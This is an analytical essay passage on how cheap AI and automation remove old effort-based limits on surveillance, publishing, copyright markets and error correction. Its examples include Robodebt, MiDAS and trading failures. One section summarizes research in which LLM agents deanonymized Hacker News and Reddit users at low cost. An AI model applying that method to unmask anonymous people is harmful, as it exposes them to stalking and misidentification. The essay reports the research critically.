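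Kerr had proposed a different approach, equilibrium-adjustment, in 2011. Judges should tighten the rules on police when a new tool gives police more power and loosen them when it helps criminals. Cars made it easier for smugglers to escape, for instance, and courts responded by letting police search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to think it contained contraband. The aim is to restore the balance that existed before the new tool, so a judge can set a rule for the tool without having to add up sightings.

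The majority in *Chatrie* did something similar by requiring the same protection for any amount of phone location data. Judges therefore don't have to decide how many hours of data are too many, but they still have to decide which kinds of data to protect. Alito asked whether police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and the majority didn't answer him.

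Restoring an old balance also assumes that it was a good one. Before phones kept location records, some robbers got away because nobody had seen where they went, and it isn't obvious that the law should preserve their chance of escape. The old balance may also be hard to identify, because people get used to being watched. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law relies on social norms to decide what counts as a violation, but ignores small intrusions such as doorbell cameras and smart glasses. Each one may be too minor to complain about, but together they change what people expect, so the next intrusion seems minor too. This resembles the case of the Harmless Torturers, except that the victims may also stop feeling that anything is wrong.

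*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes directly limiting how many searches and seizures police can carry out in a given period, much as a budget limits what a department can spend. Officers would again have to decide who was worth investigating, as they did when covertly following a car cost $275 an hour. The limit would work the same way whether people or machines did the searching. Someone would still have to decide what counts as one search, since Google's first response about the credit union could be counted as one or as 19.

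### Putting names to anonymous accounts

The same two effects threaten people who write online under invented names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents built on language models could identify these writers. A woman might mention her city in one post, her job in another and her old university in a third. Each post reveals little about who she is, but very few people may match all three details.

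Lermen and colleagues cite a well-known finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, birth date and gender are together enough to identify 87% of Americans. Each fact alone would leave thousands of candidates, but a rough calculation shows why the combination identifies most people. Suppose 8,000 people live in a ZIP code, 4,000 of them women, and the women's birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days. The chance that none of the other 3,999 women shares a particular woman's birth date is (1 − 1/29,200)^3,999, or about 87%.

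In their main test, Lermen and colleagues tried the agents on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized what each person had written and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web for the person behind the summary. It correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52%.

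These people had revealed their identities on purpose, so they were probably less careful than someone who wanted to stay anonymous. Another test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine and misidentified two. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so they can't be certain.

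A further experiment shows how much combining details matters. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films and split each user's comments into two profiles. They then tried to match the profiles using only which films people had discussed, when, and what they thought of them. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned just one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

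The agents relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, and mainly saved time. If an investigator needed three hours per account at $50 an hour, 100,000 accounts would cost $15 million and keep 150 people busy for a year. At $1 to $4 each, the agents could attempt them all for $100,000 to $400,000. The people behind the accounts would be no better off if investigators exposed them instead. But only a government or a large company could have paid those investigators, while a stalker interested in one account can easily afford $4.

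Cheap searches also put strangers at risk of being wrongly identified. The agent gave a wrong name for about 7% of the Hacker News users. At that rate, it would give about 7,400 wrong names for 100,000 accounts. If it were wrong just as often about people who were really trying to hide, but correctly identified only a tenth as many, it would name about 6,700 people correctly and 7,400 wrongly.

### Data that the government can buy

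Governments can buy a lot of personal data instead of demanding it. Bang and Gallagher, in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, report that US agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought information from data brokers. Browsing histories and phone locations are for sale, and agencies increasingly use AI to analyze what they buy.

In early 2026 this became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department demanded that Claude be available for all lawful uses, according to a Lawfare article sharply critical of the department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, months of negotiations broke down because the company wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth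 then announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. But it argued that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore still allow a great deal of surveillance.

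There is a reasonable case for the department's demand. Legislators and courts answer to the public in ways that a software company doesn't, and officials might not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations they may carry out. The department may not have wanted Claude for mass surveillance in any case. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University, quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), thought that purpose seemed unlikely, given the restrictions in US law.

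Those restrictions don't seem to cover purchases, though. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, says in Gizmodo's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Mass Surveillance Amid Pentagon’s Fight With Anthropic* that the department's purchases are technically legal. His group is no ally of the department, having filed a court brief with the ACLU that stressed the importance of Anthropic's push for limits on surveillance (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden told Gizmodo that using AI to build profiles of Americans from this data should not be allowed, whatever the current "outdated laws" permit.

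So the disagreement is about whether the legality of each purchase is enough to justify the practice. If an agency may buy the records and pay analysts to read them, the parity argument implies that it may also have Claude read them. But spending one hour on each of about 260 million American adults would take 130,000 analysts a year. Lawmakers who never restricted such purchases may have unknowingly relied on the cost of that labor to limit surveillance, as Surden would predict.

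*Chatrie*, which came a few months later, doesn't resolve this, because the police in that case compelled Google to hand over its records rather than buying them. A supplier's contract can fill the gap only if other suppliers insist on the same terms. Axios reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly rule out analyzing purchased data.

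## When cheap output fills shared markets and queues

Reducing the time and money a task takes removes limits on producing things as well as on watching people. Nobody used to need a rule about how many novels or scientific papers one person could put out in a month, because writing them took so long. Language models have made writing quick and inexpensive, but readers and the people who decide which papers to publish have no more time than before.

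### Acts that depend on how crowded the system is

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) claimed that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system when someone performs it. A lone settler who empties his waste into a river harms nobody, because the water breaks it down before anyone else drinks it. If a million city dwellers do the same for the same reason, they poison the river. Each of their acts differs from the settler's only in how many other people are doing it.

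This conflicts with the parity argument's second premise, that the number of other cases doesn't matter to this one. A hardship fund with limited money was an exception to that premise. If Hardin is right, the exception covers every act that uses up something people share, whether a person or a machine does it.

Hardin also explained why people carry on when they can see the damage. Suppose 100 herdsmen share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but costs the herdsmen $200 between them in lost grazing. The owner bears only $2 of that loss, so he adds the cow, and the other 99 reason the same way. In a later essay, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin added that one selfish person is enough to start this, because the others see that they are losing out and some stop holding back.

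One more paper can delay other people's papers much more in a crowded queue than in a quiet one. Suppose a moderator checks papers in the order they arrive and can handle 20 a day on average. The papers arrive at random, and some take longer to check than others. In the standard model of such a queue, if *a* papers arrive each day, a paper waits an average of 1/(20 − *a*) days for its decision. One extra paper delays the papers behind it by an average total of *a*/(20 − *a*)² days.

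| Papers arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Total delay one extra paper causes others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 days | 0.1 days |
| 15 | 0.2 days | 0.6 days |
| 18 | 0.5 days | 4.5 days |
| 19 | 1 day | 19 days |

If two authors submitted equally good papers, one in a quiet year and one in a busy year, the second paper would add 190 times as much waiting time for other people. At 20 papers a day, the queue grows without limit. An author who can't see the queue may not deserve blame for the added waiting, but the moderator can see the queue and may be the only person able to act.

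### Two judges on learning to write

A flood of competing works can also harm the market for a book, even if none of them copy it. This harm, called market dilution, became a legal issue because companies copy books to train language models. American copyright law forbids copying without permission unless the copying is "fair use". Judges weigh four factors to decide this, including whether the copier is making something new and how the copying affects the market for the original. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled two days apart on whether training was fair use, and they disagreed about dilution.

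In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought and scanned millions of printed ones. The authors were the first to compare the model to a person, arguing that training a model is like training someone to read and write, so they should be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts," he wrote. Authors may charge for a copy of a book, but he thought it would be unthinkable to charge people each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

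The authors also predicted an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed they were right, but he compared their complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same result. In his view, copyright law exists to encourage original works and does not protect authors from competition.

He ruled that the training was fair use. Scanning the printed books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed. He ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion before the trial. A court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

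In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write. He argued that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing books with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity they would otherwise take. Earlier courts had paid little attention to market dilution because they were usually comparing an original with one later work, and one similar book rarely does much damage. Chhabria thought a technology that could produce millions of similar books was different.

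Chhabria expected the damage to be uneven. People would still buy Agatha Christie's books, but a new writer like her might never get noticed. Gardening guides, news articles and typical romance or spy novels seemed more likely to be harmed than a celebrity's memoir.

Even so, Chhabria ruled for Meta, because the thirteen authors had barely mentioned dilution. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on sales of their books shortly after Llama 3 came out, and the authors offered no figures in reply. They hadn't shown that Llama could write books that competed with theirs, that readers would buy those books instead, or that training on copyrighted books made the problem worse. On that last point, he thought the right comparison was with a world in which models exist but learned from other texts. He made clear that he expected better-prepared authors to win.

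### How many schoolchildren?

Judge Alsup imagined a class of children and Judge Chhabria imagined one person with a model, but the fair comparison is with as many trained writers as it would take to produce the same number of books. Suppose a publisher buys a library of romance novels, hires 1,000 ghostwriters to study it, and publishes 10,000 new romances a year. Established romance writers would lose sales, just as they would to a model, but few people would say that the ghostwriters owed them money for reading their books.

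That favors Alsup, because it suggests that competing books don't wrong anyone merely by being numerous. But the ghostwriters read books that the publisher had bought, while Meta made copies without permission, and Chhabria's argument is about those copies. Copying a book to make something very different may be excusable if it does little harm to the market, but he thinks it isn't when the harm is large enough. On this reading, volume changes the verdict without any new principle, as it did when the benefits office grew large enough to need auditors.

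Schoolchildren also differ from models in that they grow up to buy books, a difference neither judge discussed. A country that teaches twice as many children to read and write will have more authors but also more book buyers, while a model adds books without adding readers.

The remedy Chhabria had in mind fits the problem badly. He expected companies that lost such cases to pay for licenses and carry on. Licenses would compensate the authors whose books a company used, but a licensed model could write as many romances as an unlicensed one. The next Agatha Christie, who hasn't published anything yet, would have nothing to license. The cost probably wouldn't slow companies down, either. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licensing books, and it expected revenue of at least $460 billion from generative AI over ten years.

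### What other courts and lawyers have said

The US Copyright Office, whose views don't bind courts, had already endorsed the idea of dilution in a May 2025 report on training generative AI. It admitted this was uncharted territory, but thought the speed and scale at which models produce material created a serious risk to the market for works of the same kind. It gave the example of thousands of AI-written romance novels taking sales from the human-written ones the model was trained on.

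The legal-research company Ross Intelligence copied summaries of points of law from its rival Westlaw to train a search engine. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the first ruling on AI training by an American appeals court, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw by using its material for a very similar purpose. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) points out that Ross's system didn't generate new content. The objection to Ross would also apply to a rival with only ten customers, so the court didn't need to settle whether volume matters.

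The argument has now moved to New York, where authors and news organizations are suing OpenAI. Sag (2026), a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that individual rights are poorly suited to collective harms such as dilution. If 10,000 novelists each lose a few sales to a model that learned from all their books, none of them can show that copying her own book caused her loss, because the model would have been almost as good without it. This is the same excuse the Harmless Torturers had, except that here one company did all the copying, so it can't attribute the harm to anyone else.

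The campaign group Authors Alliance also opposes the dilution theory, although it represents writers. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) quotes the group's argument to the court: "A legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." A judge might later apply the rule to a writing school that photocopied short stories for its students, if enough of the graduates published. That seems unlikely at the scale of a real school, since Chhabria thought the law could tolerate a little competition. But if he is right about the principle, the rule could apply to a school large enough to swamp the market.

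Rights holders also argue that companies already sell licenses for training, so copying without one deprives them of the fee. Copyright Alliance (2026) relies on this argument in the OpenAI case. Both California judges had rejected it. Chhabria thought it circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, and the court has to decide whether they had to pay.

### Do readers want the cheap books?

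Dilution depends partly on whether people like what the models write. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes an experiment in which graduates of creative-writing programs, along with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Then 28 readers with creative-writing training and a group of college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them.

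When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers preferred the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on each author's books. After that, both groups preferred the AI's passages, the general readers by a wider margin. AI detectors flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages as machine-written but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning and writing cost a median of $81 per author, 99.7% less than a professional writer would typically earn.

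Comparing the two methods helps with the hardest of Chhabria's questions, whether copying the books makes a difference. Here it apparently did, because the same readers who had disliked the AI's imitations changed their minds once it had trained on the author's work. The experiment is much weaker evidence about sales, because a reader who enjoys 450 words may lose interest over a whole novel, and nobody had to pay. Chhabria also suspected that people choosing a novel care whether a human wrote it, and readers in a blind test can't act on that preference.

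Even small effects could add up. Suppose readers buy a million romances a year and choose at random among 10,000 titles, so that each sells 100 copies. Adding one AI-written title reduces each existing title's sales by about a hundredth of a copy. Adding 30,000 brings average sales down to 25. Real readers don't choose at random, and they might buy more books if they had more choice, so the losses would probably be smaller. They would also fall mostly on authors whom readers don't already know by name. But the example shows why a court could learn very little from evidence about any single AI-written book.

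### Twice as many papers

Scientific publishing has better figures on volume. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them, and its moderators check each one for basic suitability. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap.

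Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Nobody knows what the daily rate would have been without the limit. But a limit on each person can't hold down the total if more people submit, and 21,076 people submitting two papers each would reach October's figure.

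STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had a similar experience. Its committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public under their authors' names, and asked for a video of an author explaining each paper. The two previous conferences had drawn about 800 submissions each, but by November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. If every paper needs three reviews, the committee has to find about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400.

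If the same number of extra papers came from additional researchers writing by hand, they would take just as long to review. But the number of potential reviewers would grow roughly in proportion, because in many fields authors also review papers. When the same researchers each write twice as many papers, everyone has to review twice as much.

### Effort as a filter

Writing a paper used to take weeks or months, which kept many weak papers out of the queue without anyone having to read them. Suppose a published paper is worth $10,000 to its author's career, and reviewers accept half of strong papers but only 5% of weak ones. Submitting a strong paper is then worth $5,000 on average, and a weak one $500. If writing either takes $1,000 worth of time, only strong papers are worth writing, but if a model cuts that to $50, weak papers become worth writing too.

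Now suppose that researchers could write 100 strong papers and 900 weak ones. When writing takes a lot of work, they submit only the strong papers, and reviewers accept 50. When it takes little work, they submit all 1,000. If reviewers are as careful as before, they accept 50 strong papers and 45 weak ones, so a reader who picks an accepted paper at random has a 47% chance of getting a weak one.

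People who never use a model suffer too. A conference that has room for only 50 papers, and chooses at random among the 95 that its reviewers like, will accept about 26 strong ones. An honest author's chance of getting in has fallen from 50% to 26%, although her paper is as good as ever. If she does get in, employers are less impressed, because they know that many weak papers got in too. More submissions also make careful reviewing harder to sustain. Reviewers with a total of 3,000 hours can give 30 hours to each of 100 papers, but only three to each of 1,000.

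As with the effort of searching through court files, no one designed this protection, and editors may not have known how much they relied on it. It was also crude, because effort is a better measure of an author's time and patience than of the quality of the work.

### Competition, access and adaptation

Defenders of cheap writing can reply, as Alsup did, that competition isn't a wrong. A novelist who loses a reader to a better novel has no grounds for complaint, even if a machine wrote it. This reply is correct but incomplete, and it identifies a real difference between books and sewage. When a reader switches to an AI-written romance because she likes it more, the author she leaves loses but she gains, whereas people downstream gain nothing from dirty water.

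But the reply doesn't cover the harm to a reader who has to scroll past hundreds of bad books to find a good one, or to the author she never finds. It also doesn't cover the long-term danger that worried Chhabria. If new novelists can't earn a living, some will stop writing, and later readers will miss out on books that no model would have produced.

Models also help people who were kept out by the time and money that writing used to take. A researcher with a strong result who writes in her second language might need $6,000 worth of time and editing to produce a paper. Submitting it is worth only $5,000 to her on average, so in the example above she submits only if a model lowers that cost. If there are 50 researchers like her, the effort of writing was keeping out 50 strong papers along with the 900 weak ones. Alsup noted that Claude could help less capable writers produce books as well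 written as the plaintiffs'. The plaintiffs presented this as a harm, but the less capable writers, and perhaps their readers, would see it differently.

Bringing back the old effort, for instance by banning AI, would therefore be a mistake if another filter can work better. Institutions have often found one. In a later essay, Hardin predicted ruin only for an "unmanaged" commons, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages that had successfully shared pastures and fisheries for generations under their own rules.

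The best rule depends on where the extra papers come from. A limit of two papers a month per person would cut 900 weak papers to 60 if 30 people each submitted 30, but it would cut none if 900 people each submitted one. arXiv's October figures don't show which case is closer to the truth, though they suggest that the extra papers don't all come from a few very prolific submitters. A limit also restricts some people who aren't flooding the system, such as the head of a large laboratory who submits papers for ten students.

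In the example, a weak paper brings its author an average profit of $450 when writing costs $50, so a submission fee slightly above $450 would deter weak submissions. But many honest researchers couldn't afford the fee, particularly in poor countries. A deposit that the conference returns if it accepts the paper would be fairer. People who submit weak papers would lose it 95% of the time, so a deposit of about $475 would deter them. Someone with a strong paper would lose around $240 on average, but would still need $475 up front.

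Automated review may make checking papers as easy as writing them, and STOC lets its reviewers use AI. But authors can run the same tools before they submit and revise their papers until they pass, which makes passing a weaker sign of quality. If all conferences used the same tool, they would also tend to reject the same good papers.

Some theorists want to reduce what researchers gain from submitting so many papers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand them. A fourth paper would then do little for a candidate's career, so researchers would have less reason to write one unless it was worth reading. This seems more promising than a limit on submissions, because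 Hardin's herdsman also stops adding cows once he no longer gains from them. But it works only if most employers agree, because a department that still counted papers would give candidates a reason to keep producing them.

### What a limit on volume concedes

arXiv's limit of two papers a month is partly a substitute for checking that its moderators don't have time to do. arXiv complained about thin papers, and thinness is a fault in individual papers. If moderators could recognize a thin paper instantly, they could reject every one of them and let a productive author post ten good ones. So although arXiv will take the first two, the limit doesn't imply that every paper is fine on its own. Email companies restrict how many messages an account can send each day for much the same reason, and nobody concludes from this that each piece of spam is harmless.

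Each good paper would be fine on its own, but it is still consistent to forbid an author's third. It may be as good as the first two, but when the queue is nearly full, every paper delays other people a lot, and someone has to hold back. Giving everyone the same allowance is a reasonable way to decide who. Before October, an author who posted three good papers in a month broke no rule and probably didn't know how long the queue was. If she gets around the limit now, she takes more than her share while others wait, which is just as unfair if she wrote every word herself.

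STOC's video instead tests whether authors understand their own work, so it would make sense even if the conference received only ten papers. Someone who submits a single paper and can't explain the proof is well within the limit of five, but the committee still has good reason to object.

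## When errors spread faster than people can catch them

Conference reviewers read a paper before it appears. A benefits office often learns about a wrongful refusal only after the payments have stopped, and until someone finds the cause, the same fault keeps producing more refusals. The detection lag is the time between the start of an error and its discovery and correction. It determines how many mistakes an office makes before it puts things right:

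errors before correction = throughput × error rate × detection lag

In the earlier example, a clerk decides 20 files a day, a program decides 20,000, and both wrongly refuse 2%. If 30 working days pass before the correction, the clerk makes 20 × 0.02 × 30 = 12 errors and the program makes 12,000.

A thousand clerks with the same lag would also make 12,000 errors, so the formula alone gives no reason to treat the program differently. But the clerks' lag may be shorter, because somebody reads every file. Suppose all 1,000 follow the same bad manual, and each has an independent 1% chance per day of noticing the fault and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it on the first day is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Software that applies the same bad rule will never report it unless someone has built a check for that kind of fault.

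A count of errors also understates the harm from delay, because each claimant goes without money until the office corrects the mistake. At the end of a 30-day lag, the earliest victims have waited 30 days and the latest have hardly waited, so the average wait is 15 days. Total waiting is therefore throughput × error rate × lag² ÷ 2, which comes to 180 days for the clerk's claimants and 180,000 for the program's. Because the lag is squared, halving it would cut the total to a quarter, while halving the error rate would only cut it in half.

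### What it costs to check

An office could have a person check every file before the decision takes effect. At ten minutes a file, checking 20,000 files a day would take about 417 people working eight hours each. At $200 each, they would cost about $83,000 a day, which is still cheaper than 1,000 clerks but uses up much of the program's saving. A manager may prefer to shorten the check. If one person had to approve all 20,000 files in an eight-hour day, they would have 1.44 seconds for each.

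Finding out that something is wrong takes much less work than finding everyone it has harmed. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 150 files has a 95% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98^150). Three people can check that many files in a day. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of files, so a large office has an advantage here, because a lone clerk would need more than seven days just to produce 150 files.

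Rare faults are harder to catch with spot checks. If a fault affects one file in 10,000, reviewers must check about 30,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding it, which takes 200 days at 150 files a day. By then, a program that processes about 20,000 files a day will have made about 400 errors of that kind.

Sampling also works only if reviewers can recognize a wrong decision. If they accept a bad rule themselves, they will approve every file the program decided under it.

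### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later examined it. Commissioner Catherine Holmes presented the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which made 57 recommendations.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden $13,000.

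Before Robodebt, staff sometimes averaged incomes, but they could also ask an employer for payslips. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, the department fully automated its existing procedures, hoping to raise as many debts in a week as it usually raised in a year. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. If it met its target, the old pace was roughly 20,000 a year, and the new pace was about fifty times faster.

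Much of what was wrong with Robodebt would have been wrong without this increase. The system used simple division, not AI, to average a person's annual income. That average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not by itself prove a debt. A clerk who raised one debt on that evidence alone would also have acted unlawfully. Making recipients disprove a debt, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier, would have been unfair even if it had happened to only one person.

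Scale helps explain why the department removed the human checks. If it took three hours to obtain and read one person's payslips, 20,000 cases a week would keep 1,500 people busy. Paying those people would have reduced the large savings the government expected. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission, which called removing the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

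Greater volume also meant more victims. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account, the government claimed $1.7 billion from 453,000 people. At 20,000 people a year, that would have taken more than 22 years. The Greens also cite the commission's finding that the scheme, which was meant to save money, cost the government a net $565 million after refunds and other expenses.

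People identified the fault years before the government acted on it. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Victims, public servants and legal experts then complained for almost five years while ministers dismissed or ignored them, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The statement came from the ministers' political opponents, but the dates support it. The government ended the scheme only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

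Better monitoring would probably have done little good, since officials already had the information. Automation increased the number of people affected while officials ignored that information. A minister who put off a decision for a week would have exposed about 400 more people to the scheme at the old pace, but exposed 20,000 at the new one.

Enough compliance officers ordered to average incomes and ignore payslips would have done just as much harm. Some might have refused, or at least made an exception for a caller who read out her payslips over the phone, but it would be unwise to rely on that, because Robodebt continued even though public servants objected to it.

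### False fraud charges in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. According to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, MiDAS searched the records of employers and claimants and flagged possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the person's mailbox on the benefits website and allowed ten days for a reply. A letter followed, charging the person with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the system began taking money from wages and tax refunds.

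Someone who had found a job and stopped claiming benefits had little reason to check that mailbox. So the people best placed to report a mistake often didn't know they had been accused, and the state had removed one of the ordinary ways of catching errors sooner.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this error rate was for decisions the computer made. If the reviewed cases were typical, MiDAS falsely accused more than 500 people in an average week, and each week's delay in stopping it added about that many more.

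In most cases no human reviewed the decision at any stage, but staff took part in some. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 fraud cases from the same years. The agency reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed in 2017. If people helped decide most of these cases, they may have cut the error rate roughly in half. But it isn't clear how many cases staff handled, and either staff or the computer may have received the easier ones, so the comparison is only suggestive.

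Even if human involvement accounts for the whole difference, an agency whose fraud accusations are wrong almost half the time is not checking them properly. Both figures are disastrous compared with the imaginary benefits office's 2% error rate, and the people wrongly accused would deserve an apology even if there had been only 20 of them.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024), and its penalties brought in money. A fund made up mostly of fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Overpaying claimants by that much would have alarmed the accountants within months. The agency began requiring staff to review the accusations shortly before the state auditor published a scathing report.

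### When even minutes are too long

Officials in Australia and Michigan had time to act, and could have halted the notices for a month while they looked into the complaints. In financial markets, the damage may be done before anyone understands what is happening, so speed is itself a problem.

Maner's 1996 paper, which also describes the half-cent bank theft, uses programmed trading as an example of errors spreading faster than people can catch them. American share prices fell sharply on two days in September 1986, and many analysts thought computers had accelerated the fall. Traders had programs that looked for small differences between the price of shares and the price of futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price later. Many programs found the same opportunity at once and sold together, which pushed prices down and led other investors to sell as well. Maner observed that anyone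 could have done the calculations on paper, but prices would have changed and the opportunity gone before they finished. Enough people working together could have matched the number of calculations a program did, but they would still have been too slow to make these trades.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, was far quicker. American share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day when they dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. TraderPlanet quotes these figures from a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier.

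The regulators traced the crash to an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm programmed to aim for sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If this reselling raised the total to 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no more people wanted to own the contracts.

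The same investor had earlier sold 75,000 contracts, partly by hand, over more than five hours instead of 20 minutes, and the market did not crash. Comparing the two sales comes close to holding volume fixed and changing only speed, but the comparison isn't clean, because investors were already nervous on May 6 and the earlier sale had taken account of price. Prosecutors later blamed part of the day's turmoil on a London trader who had been placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

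The exchange's software stopped the fall by halting trading in the futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. No official could have decided on that pause in time. When machines interact too fast for people to intervene, people have to decide in advance when the machines should stop.

Knight Capital, a trading firm, had no such stop in place on August 1, 2012. It had left an old function in its order-routing software, and in late July it installed new code incorrectly, so some new orders triggered the old function. The software no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept trading. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* reports that it made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. That is about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 per second. The firm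 lost more than $460 million.

Knight's employees had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error. The SEC found that nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too. They had 45 minutes to intervene, but they needed that time to work out which intervention was right.

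If a person can enter an order every 30 seconds, placing 4 million in 45 minutes would take about 44,000 people. Some of them would surely have asked why a customer who wanted a few hundred shares needed another 19,000 trades. But the case doesn't call for a new principle, because a firm that can lose $10 million a minute has an ordinary duty to set a limit at which its machines stop. American regulations already required brokers to have such controls.

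### Approval in a second or two

People are supposed to catch such errors where the law requires human approval. But if the number of cases rises and the number of reviewers doesn't, reviewers have less time for each case.

ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to reject claims in batches, without opening patients' files. A lawsuit described in Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) alleged that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

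All 300,000 refusals would have taken the doctors about 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000.

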